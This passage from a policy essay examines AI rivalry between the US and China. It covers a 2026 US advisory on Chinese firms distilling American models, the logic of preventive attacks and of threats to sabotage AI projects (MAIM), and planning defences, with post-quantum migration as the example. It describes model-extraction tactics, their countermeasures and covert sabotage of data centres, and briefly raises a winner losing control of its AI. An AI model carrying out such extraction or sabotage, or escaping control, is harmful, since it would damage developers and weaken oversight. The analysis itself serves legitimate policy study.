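Nobody has produced public evidence that officials changed an assessment of AI. The 2026 AI section gave China less emphasis, which would suit a president who wanted a good relationship with Xi, but the agencies had also reorganised the document by subject and discussed China at more length elsewhere. In a 2011 book on earlier cases, the political scientist Joshua Rovner found that leaders put the most pressure on intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face strong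 opposition at home. Trump has said publicly that whoever wins AI wins, and that America is far ahead. An analyst who found the lead shrinking, or who doubted that there was a race, would contradict one of those statements.

### Letting the rival know

When a government publishes what it knows about a rival's programme, the rival learns what it knows too. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, gave a speech making clear that the United States knew it had far more nuclear striking power than the Soviet Union. He wanted to end Khrushchev's bluffing over Berlin, and he reassured Americans who still believed in a missile gap. But some historians think the exposure also helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

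Disclosure can deter a rival by showing that it has been caught, or provoke it by humiliating it in public. It can also reveal how the information was obtained. Agencies therefore prefer to keep quiet, but secrecy can also keep warnings from people who need them. In 1941, the U.S. Navy did not share its war warning with Army intelligence in Hawaii because it wanted to protect its sources.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is the fullest American disclosure about Chinese AI so far. It was published on 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making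 millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and training their own models on the answers. They called this the "critical core" of the companies' development, not a supplement to it, and wrote that the companies had hidden behind resellers known as transfer stations, which disguise where a request comes from.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published similar complaints in February, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House followed in April, weeks before a planned Trump visit to Beijing. The agencies probably relied in part on the companies' records, since a company can see who is querying its models. American labs gain if Washington treats their cheapest competitors as thieves, but the labs' complaints may still be true.

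The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies alleged only awareness, not direction, and hedged even that. A government that tolerates copying by its companies needs a different policy response from one that orders it.

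### How good was the evidence?

The agencies were unusually specific, listing for each of the main companies the American models it had queried and the skills it had wanted, such as mathematics or programming. But they did not show the account records or explain how they had matched disguised requests to a particular Chinese laboratory, so readers had to trust them on the central point. The state-run Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complained that they had provided no evidence at all, which is only a slight exaggeration.

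The passage on DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied from a list of models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three was released. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek updated under the same names. But they also claimed that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure was for the original V3, which could have drawn on GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not on models from 2025, so most of the list is irrelevant to that claim.

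The basic charge may still be true. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents also showed that Beijing encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though distillation is legal and common elsewhere. This is stronger public evidence than the agencies offered, because anyone can read a patent. But it mainly concerns smaller models for practical jobs, and doesn't establish that copying is central to what DeepSeek or Moonshot does.

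### What China answered, and what changed

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral method used worldwide, and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered talks between the two governments.

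Beijing had given much the same two-part answer in July, when Americans accused Moonshot of copying their models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. Beijing would have had less need of the second argument if it had expected to win on the facts.

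The ministry also presented the September notice as proof that the United States wanted technological "hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. American agencies could have predicted this, since they had written in their 2025 assessment that Beijing sees Washington's measures as part of a concerted effort to contain China. In their 2026 assessment, they warned that making American satellites harder to attack would create a security dilemma for rivals, but the AI section praises the "first-mover advantage" of global leadership without considering how Beijing would interpret this.

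Washington had tried a private approach first. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official quoted by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation and made no concrete commitment, but said it was open to acting against real theft. That was more than Beijing conceded in public two months later. Regulators can admit in private that some of their companies may have gone too far, but a public accusation forces a ministry to defend them.

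But a private complaint could not have warned all the companies that needed to look for disguised requests. The agencies explained that Chinese developers spread their requests over many providers so that no single one would notice. They advised American companies to share information and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected copying. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. Publishing the advice also warned the copiers, who, according to NSA, CISA and FBI, already had ways to test for such tricks. The advice may still work, since a developer who has to check every answer for sabotage gains less from copying.

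Trump and Xi still held their summit later that month, so the notice did not wreck diplomacy. It is less clear whether it deterred anyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions were an option, but by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile added technical barriers, including limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation. On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that chip restrictions and the crackdown together threatened Chinese progress. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing overseas. That forecast is about access to chips,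 which Washington can restrict without publishing what its agencies know.

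## The argument for attacking a programme before it matures

The ministers in the invented case have one option that needs no agreement from the rival and, if they choose covert sabotage, no explanation to the voters. They could wreck the programme while it is still four to seven years from producing anything dangerous. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The capability will shift power greatly in the rival's favour.
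2. The shift will last.
3. The rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.
4. An attack would stop the programme, or delay it long enough to matter.
5. Waiting would leave the ministers' country worse off than attacking now.

The argument fails if any of these five premises is false. If the premises were independent, a minister who was 80% sure of each should be only about 33% sure that all five are true. In practice they are related, because someone who expects AI to improve explosively will find most of them easier to believe. That raises the 33% figure, but it also means that if this forecast is wrong, several premises could be false together.

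### Why a promise is not enough

The claim that a rival cannot promise restraint comes from research on why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should almost always be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the American political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why sensible leaders may still fail to reach one. The first is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and can gain by misrepresenting them. The second is that a side may be unable to make a promise that the other has reason to believe, which is called a commitment problem.

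Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for two years, and a war would cost each of them 10. If they fight now, the stronger state has an 80% chance of taking everything for both years. War is therefore worth 150 to the stronger state (80% of 200, minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 155 and 45.

Now suppose the weaker state is rising, and by the second year the other state's chance of winning a war will have dropped to 30%. The declining state could then get only 20 by threatening war (30% of 100, minus 10). Even if the rising state handed over all 100 in the first year, the declining state could count on only 120 in total, less than the 150 it expects from attacking at once. To match that, it would need at least 50 in the second year, but the rising state will have no reason by then to give up more than 20. So they fight, although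 both would do better if the declining state could trust the rising state's promise to give up more in the second year.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 70%, it could count on 160 and would have no reason to attack. Robert Powell, another American political scientist, argued in 2006 that wars of this kind happen only when power shifts so far and so fast that concessions today cannot make up for it.

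Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would make the problem unusually severe. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and allies. But Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that other countries could not punish a state whose AI had given it a decisive advantage over all of them. If its leaders could guarantee that they would share the new wealth and leave others alone, most governments would prefer that to risking a nuclear war, but nobody knows how the leaders could guarantee it.

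Rising states may have more ways to show restraint than the argument for early attack implies. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising one is hostile and responds with limited containment short of war. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In this model, preventive war makes sense only when the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals conflict. American restrictions on chip exports could work as containment of this kind, but only if officials in Washington were ready to change their minds when Beijing cooperated.

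### How sure a government would need to be

Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival's secret programme succeeded. An attack would certainly stop the programme, but the spending, deaths, retaliation and lost allies would amount to a loss of 20. If the probability that the programme exists is *p*, the government's average loss from doing nothing is 100 × *p*. Attacking therefore looks worthwhile when *p* is above 20%. If the loss from attacking were 50, the threshold would be 50%.

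Ministers who attack whenever suspicion reaches 20% will often be wrong. Of the targets they attack on a suspicion of 30%, seven in ten will have no programme. A small disagreement among analysts could also determine whether ministers attack. In the earlier example of a search that found nothing, the remaining suspicion was about 15% if the search was good and 26% if it was poor, so ministers would attack only if the analysts rated their own search as poor.

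The bar also depends on how likely the attack is to work. If it has only a 50% chance of stopping the programme, it prevents half as much expected damage, so the bar doubles from 20% to 40%.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) also models the rival's choice of whether to start a programme. A weaker state, knowing that it might be attacked, decides whether to invest in a capability that would shift power in its favour. The investment takes time to mature, so a stronger state can attack before the shift happens. The stronger state first receives a signal, which may fail to reveal the investment, and then chooses between attacking and making an offer.

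If the stronger state can see the weaker state's investment perfectly, there is no war. The weaker state doesn't start a programme large enough to justify an attack, because it knows the attack would come. The threat of preventive war therefore preserves peace, but on terms that favour the stronger state.

Hidden investment leads to a much worse result. Suppose a programme costs the rival 10 and is worth 20 to it if it matures undisturbed. If the ministers never attacked without proof, the rival would gain by starting one in secret, and the ministers should expect that. If they always attacked, the rival would not start one, and the attacks would be pointless. Neither policy can last. In the stable outcome, the rival starts a programme just often enough to keep the ministers' suspicion at their threshold for attacking, and the ministers attack half the time, which makes the rival indifferent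 between starting and not starting.

If an attack brings the attacker losses of 20, the threshold for attacking is a 20% chance that the rival has a programme, so four out of five attacks hit a country without one. If the losses are 50, half of the attacks do. Mistaken attacks therefore happen in 40% of these confrontations when losses are 20 and in 25% when they are 50. Lower losses make real programmes rarer, but the ministers attack just as often, because how often they must attack depends on what the rival stands to gain, not on their own losses.

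Debs and Monteiro argue that a powerful state may attack a weak one on ambiguous evidence even if nobody has lied or reasoned badly, and they use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. Many American officials expected the invasion to be easy, which fits their argument. Washington's decision not to wait for more evidence fits less well, because UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and were still producing it.

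AI fits the model only partly. Investment in AI is partly visible and partly hidden, because outsiders can see large data centres but not what their owners are training in them. A threat of attack also deters best when the investment has no use beyond the weapon. A state that gives up a bomb loses little else, but few governments would give up AI that they expect to make their whole economy richer.

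### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Israel and the United States have carried out the best-known preventive attacks on unfinished weapons programmes.

| Attack | Evidence beforehand | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | A French-built reactor, not yet running, under international inspection | Unclear, and perhaps none |
| Syria, September 2007 | Photographs from inside a secret, nearly finished reactor | Syria never visibly rebuilt it |
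| Iran, June 2025 | Uranium enriched to 60%, which UN inspectors had measured | Official estimates range from a few months to two years or more |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Bombed sites and a stock of enriched uranium that inspectors could no longer check | Unsettled |

Israel knew a great deal about Iraq's Osirak reactor, but not what Saddam Hussein would do with it. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services both opposed the attack on the reactor. Iraq would have struggled to make plutonium there without French technicians or international inspectors noticing. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting without a firm plan towards the ability to build a bomb, and that the attack pushed Saddam into a determined, secret effort. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors were surprised by how far that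 effort had progressed.

The raid's defenders reply that it deprived Iraq of its route to plutonium, and that the 1991 war would have been far more dangerous against an Iraq with a bomb. But the programme continued until the war and the inspections that followed ended it. A reaction like Iraq's also raises the probability of a programme needed to justify an attack. If attacking a country with no programme creates a 30% chance that it will start one and succeed, and the other numbers stay the same, that threshold rises from 20% to about 38%.

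The evidence on Syria was better. Israel obtained photographs of a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. American analysts were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify bombing another country on that basis. Israel, which had more to lose from a Syrian bomb, required less certainty and attacked on much the same evidence.

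UN inspectors concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. The raid had lasting results partly because Syria depended on North Korean help and partly because civil war broke out in 2011, which the Israeli planners could not have foreseen.

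In March 2025 American agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons work he suspended in 2003. Israel said it had newer evidence and attacked on 13 June. The United States joined nine days later. The Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months, the CIA's director spoke of years, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years. These officials may have been measuring different things, since Iran could have resumed some enrichment long before it rebuilt the sites.

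On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran, and the Trump administration cited the nuclear danger as one of several reasons. Yet Gabbard told senators in a written statement that March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 bombing. If she was right, Washington did not need a second attack to stop enrichment, though it could still worry about the roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had made before the bombing. Otherwise, the first attack had held off Iran's rebuilding for about eight months at most.

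None of these targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. China became a nuclear power that nobody could safely attack, as supporters of a preventive attack had feared, but it has never used a nuclear weapon.

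### Would AI shift power, and for how long?

Fearon's work on commitment problems underlies the preventive argument, but he doubts that the argument applies to AGI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear deterrence would persist, because a state with AGI could escape it only by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stopping every one that survived.

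Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons would mean finding and hitting all its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not give a leader a reliable estimate of success. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, partly because states can deliver nuclear weapons by other means. He points out that North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, a country made much richer by AGI still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

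Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less reassured in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government no grounds for an attack. As Fearon notes, if analysts may assume AI has any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no defence against them.

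Fearon also accepts that his argument has limits. Improved targeting could make leaders quicker to shoot in a crisis, and AGI could help a state seize marginal territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have more to fear.

Informed people disagree widely about how much power is at stake. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had also investigated the question put the chance at under 10%. If a rival's decisive advantage would do a country 100 units of harm and attacking would do it 20, then attacking a programme that is certain to succeed looks worthwhile when the chance of that advantage is 50%, but not when it is 10%. Another reader expected rivals to see such a system mostly as a harmless commercial product whose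 military uses would grow slowly, as those of computers did.

How long a shift would last is just as uncertain. Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones in late 2026, and a state that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to start a war. An AI lead also brings little military power until armed forces and factories adopt the technology, which gives the other side more time. The premise that the shift will last therefore depends heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a lead of months grows into one that nobody can close.

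### Would an attack work, and is waiting worse?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus, one of China's largest AI data centres, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk counted 2.7 million in the whole country. If both figures are about right, destroying the campus would remove about 3% of the country's total. It would not destroy the models, because their owners can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. AI resembles Iran's programme more than Syria's in this respect, since Iran's knowledge and material did not depend on a single site.

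An attack could still cause serious delay in some circumstances. China cannot easily replace advanced chips while export controls last, and a lab may gather a large share of its computing power in one place for an important training run. But an attacker would need to know which building mattered and when, and satellite pictures don't show this.

Leaders may be tempted by any method that promises quick results. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* compares twelve shifts in power among great powers between 1860 and 1945. In most cases, declining states that planned to win through rapid manoeuvre went to war, while those that expected a long war of attrition let the shift pass. Twelve cases from before the nuclear age are thin evidence. Still, covert sabotage looks more like a plan for rapid manoeuvre than one for attrition, and leaders who think it quick and easy may not prepare for what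 follows.

Advocates of a preventive attack also undervalue the information that a government can gain by waiting. Suppose ministers put the chance that a secret programme exists at 40%. Another year of intelligence collection would show whether it does, but an attack would then bring losses of 30 units instead of 20. If they attack now, they lose 20 for certain. If they wait, they lose 30 only if the programme exists, so their expected loss is 12.

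A real programme might mature during that year, before they could attack. In this example, attacking at once is the better choice only if the chance of that exceeds about 29%, and the chance is far lower for a programme four to seven years from success. The ministers would have a stronger case for haste if the programme were about to become much harder to reach, or if another year of collection would teach them little. With AI, another year may well teach them little, because a lab may not know what its own model will be able to do.

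### Threats to disable AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will use the threat of such attacks to restrain one another. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt was formerly at Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

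Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state that races to build superintelligence alone. It would endanger every country if it lost control of the AI, and it could dominate its rivals if it kept control. They argue that rivals will accept neither outcome, so they will disable the project first, starting with espionage and covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the world is already in this situation.

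"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence through the threat of sabotage will take effort to keep stable. It recommends that governments agree on what each level of sabotage means, so that nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a war, and that they build large data centres far from cities. It also recommends enough openness about data centres for rivals to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

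In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness about the investment leads to peace, which supports half of this plan. But the easy sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on also makes states readier to attack, which leads to more attacks on innocent targets when projects are hidden. Mutual sabotage would therefore be most dangerous if it came before openness. Cyber weapons already exist, but there are no inspections of AI data centres.

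The behaviour of American companies also casts doubt on the claim that the threat works today. Four of them announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and their government says it intends to win. They might still hold back closer to superintelligence, but no one has agreed where the limit is. It is harder to set a limit for AI than for a nuclear launch, which is a single event, because a country can add chips and train larger models a little at a time. Delaney replies in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but it would probably intrude more if it knew that NATO countries would never do so.

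Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it attacks effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

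The same odds imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could start a wider war. Delaney's odds are personal judgements, and their product is sensitive to changes in them. Raising each by 15 percentage points gives about 48%, and lowering each by 20 points gives 8%. He also treats each country as a unified actor, which he admits fits the United States poorly as long as private companies make the main decisions about AI.

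Other writers want to avoid such threats altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to cripple and concentrate on avoiding disaster, whether or not it wins a race.

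### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that the chance of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. Its framework has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Across three scenarios, the paper finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

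That finding reverses the usual assumption that a desperate state attacks the leader when it falls behind. It is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works and what it is worth, and may have new weapons to attack with. The state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against an opponent at least as strong. If the finding is right, Chinese planners have more reason to fear an American attack after an American breakthrough than Americans have to fear a Chinese attack before one.

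Burdette and Demelash do not put a number on "low", and they are writing about war, whereas Delaney's odds include covert sabotage that might never lead to war. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. In a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, it describes the danger as greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Leaders would also have to think they could attack without starting a general war. In those conditions, they "might roll the iron dice".

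Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons for doubting that states will attack. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine them going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as President Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could also increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's advanced chips, ends in war.

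Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing. It might lead to preventive war, the country that races might lose to its rival, or the winner might lose control of its AI, which they think could threaten human survival. Because of these dangers, and because China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, they want Washington to put safety ahead of speed, even without an agreement.

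Official disbelief in superintelligence, one of the reasons given for doubting that states will attack, is already weakening. In October Trump named a White House task force the Super Intelligence Force, and in November *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion. Neither government has shown that it expects superintelligence soon, but Chinese and American officials can no longer be sure that the other side regards it as fiction.

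Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more than the facts. If leaders wrongly think that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them, they may attack, even if Fearon is right that no AI could provide that power. Mueller also warns against assuming that China wants to attack at all. Its leaders may be content to wait for Americans to reach AGI, then copy it and put it to better use. An attack would destroy what they hoped to copy.

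Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack:

- **Protect and preempt.** A government can make its AI industry harder to damage, or weaken the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Defences are costly and may leave gaps, while striking the rival's weapons could start the war that the government wanted to avoid.
- **Threaten and respond.** A government can promise retaliation. This works better against missiles than against quiet sabotage, because an attacker that expects to stay hidden does not expect punishment. It may also doubt that anyone would risk a major war over a damaged training run.
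- **Reassure and reward.** A government can make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or showing that it has no plans to dominate. A suspicious rival will look for actions that contradict the promise, and promised benefits can stop.

These approaches can undermine one another. Some strategists recommend leaving data centres vulnerable to reassure rivals, but a government can't do that and also protect them well. Mueller thinks the ability to trace covert attacks is valuable whichever approach a government prefers, because it makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who has not attacked.

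He also advises the country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. Washington would find this advice hard to follow, because AI companies raise money by promising a transformation and get more attention than the government does. The advice also contradicts what the president says. A Chinese official who took "whoever wins AI wins" literally would already hold most of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack.

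## Preparing defences before the threat arrives

A government that decides against attacking a rival's programme can still prepare for what the programme may produce. When to begin depends on how long a defence takes to build and how much warning there will be. The ministers in the invented case expect the threat in four to seven years. If a defence takes one year to build, they can safely wait up to three years. If it takes four, they must start now to have it by the earliest date. If it takes six, the threat could arrive first even if they start now.

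Suppose a defence takes four years to prepare, and there is a 35% chance that the threat will have arrived by then. The country suffers 10 units of harm for each year it faces the threat undefended. If ministers start a year late, the country is also undefended in the fifth year. The 35% chance that the threat is already present adds 3.5 units of expected harm. The threat might also arrive during the fifth year. If the chance of that is 10%, and it arrives halfway through on average, the expected harm from the delay rises to 4 units.

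Ministers should compare this with the savings from waiting. If the defence costs 20 and the government borrows at 5%, waiting a year saves about 1 in interest. If there is also a 10% chance that they would learn from another year of intelligence that the defence is unnecessary, waiting saves another 2 on average. The total of about 3 is less than 4, so they should start now. If that chance were 20%, waiting would save almost 5 and would be the better choice.

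Ministers can often get most of the benefits of both starting a long project early and waiting to see whether the threat fades. The first year usually goes on surveys, plans and hiring, which are cheap. If that year costs 2 out of a total of 20, ministers can pay for it, keep the earliest finishing date and still cancel the other 18 if the threat fades.

The expected date of the threat can change during this time. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at its discussions on AGI gave very different timelines, but that several saw forecasts getting shorter and took this as a reason to prepare early.

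### Encryption and a machine nobody has built

Governments have prepared more for quantum computers than for any other future technology. Banks, ministries and websites protect messages with public-key encryption, which relies on problems such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. An ordinary computer might need billions of years to do this. Quantum computers exploit the physics of very small particles, and in 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor devised a method that would let a powerful one factor such a number in minutes.

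No country has yet built a quantum computer that can break current encryption, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. But part of the harm begins earlier, because a rival can copy encrypted messages today and read them once it has such a computer. This tactic is known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether an organisation has enough time. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems holding long-lived secrets must change their encryption sooner than others. Mosca's inequality expresses the problem as

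x + y > z,

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the change of encryption will take, and *z* is the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, a rival will be able to read some of the data too early.

A foreign ministry might need to keep its files secret for 20 years and take seven years to replace its encryption. If it starts in 2027, it will send its last file under the old system in 2034, and that file must stay secret until 2054. If a code-breaking machine exists in 2039, then *z* is 12 years, far less than the 27 years the ministry needs. A rival that copied the last file could read it 15 years too early. To avoid any exposure, the ministry would have had to start by 2012. Starting now cannot protect files that rivals have already copied, but each year sooner that the ministry finishes will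 protect another year of new files.

The problem is easier for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a software update. A forger usually needs the machine at the time of the forgery, so *x* is close to zero and the ministry has 12 years to do work that takes seven.

Since nobody knows *z*, an organisation has to work with probabilities. According to the security company Utimaco, Mosca estimated in April 2015 that a quantum computer had a one in seven chance of breaking some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. By that estimate, an agency that needed ten years to change its systems and six years of secrecy after that had an even chance of exposure.

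Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption have since fallen sharply. Several years ago, experts thought that breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, would take tens of millions of qubits, the computer's basic units. Physics World reports that the estimate had dropped to 100,000 by February 2026, and that the company Oratomic then lowered it to 10,000. In March, Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the encryption that protects Bitcoin. Google called this a 20-fold reduction, according to The Block's *Google warns quantum computing may break bitcoin earlier than thought*. The cryptographer Craig Costello, writing for the Australian university QUT, puts it at about tenfold.

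These numbers are still well beyond existing machines. Google's best chip has 105 qubits and IBM's Condor has 1,121, according to PC Gamer. It also quotes the cryptocurrency researcher Justin Drake, who sees at least a 10% chance that a quantum computer will break Bitcoin's encryption by 2032. Qubit counts are only a rough guide, because qubit quality also matters and Oratomic's estimate assumes a different kind of hardware. Much of the fall in the estimates came from better methods, so an analyst who watched only a rival's hardware would have missed it.

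Governments have set deadlines without waiting for agreement on *z*. Trump's order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), covers the most important federal systems except national security systems, which have their own timetable. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* gives Britain's target dates. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* announces Google's own date.

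| Who | What should be finished | By |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New encryption for exchanging secret keys | 31 December 2030 |
| United States | New digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Britain | List of systems to upgrade, and a plan | 2028 |
| Britain | High-priority upgrades | 2031 |
| Britain | All systems | 2035 |
| Google | Its own change of encryption | 2029 |

The previous American target was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). Bringing it forward protects up to five more years of messages. The order doesn't explain why signatures get an extra year, but Mosca's inequality suggests a reason. If a machine appeared in 2032, Britain's less urgent systems could be exposed for three years. The American order starts with inexpensive steps. Each agency had 30 days to put an official in charge, and the government's standards institute must finish a pilot project by the end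 of 2027.

Encryption is an unusually easy case for early preparation. Defenders know from Shor's algorithm exactly which encryption methods will fail against a powerful quantum computer, and American officials published standards for replacements in August 2024. Better encryption also hinders foreign spies without threatening anyone with attack. Governments preparing for advanced AI don't have comparable knowledge of what will fail.

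### Defences with other uses

Some preparations, such as repairing hospital software, are worth making whatever the rival does. AI companies that protect their model weights make them harder for anyone to steal, and may also give their government more warning, because a rival that cannot steal a model has to build its own. An electricity company that can restart its grid by hand can do so after a storm as well as a cyberattack.

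Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, accept that nobody knows when AI will be able to plan and carry out major cyberattacks. They recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient, rehearsing attacks in wargames, giving more officials access to AI expertise and using AI in cyber defence, none of which depends on a date. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of how the United States competes in AI.

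These measures still use money that could go elsewhere, but ministers need less certainty to justify them. Suppose a backup control centre costs 30 and would prevent 100 of damage in an AI attack. With no other use, it would be worth building only if the chance of such an attack were at least 30%. If it also prevents 25 of damage from storms and crime, a 5% chance is enough.

Other defences are useful only if a forecast is right. Quantum-resistant encryption is useful mainly if someone builds a quantum computer that can break current encryption. If nobody does, governments will have gained little beyond a better list of their systems. In 2024 the Biden administration estimated that switching federal systems, excluding national security ones, would cost about $7.1 billion over a decade. That is a reasonable price for protection against a rival reading years of government messages, even though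 the protection may never be needed.

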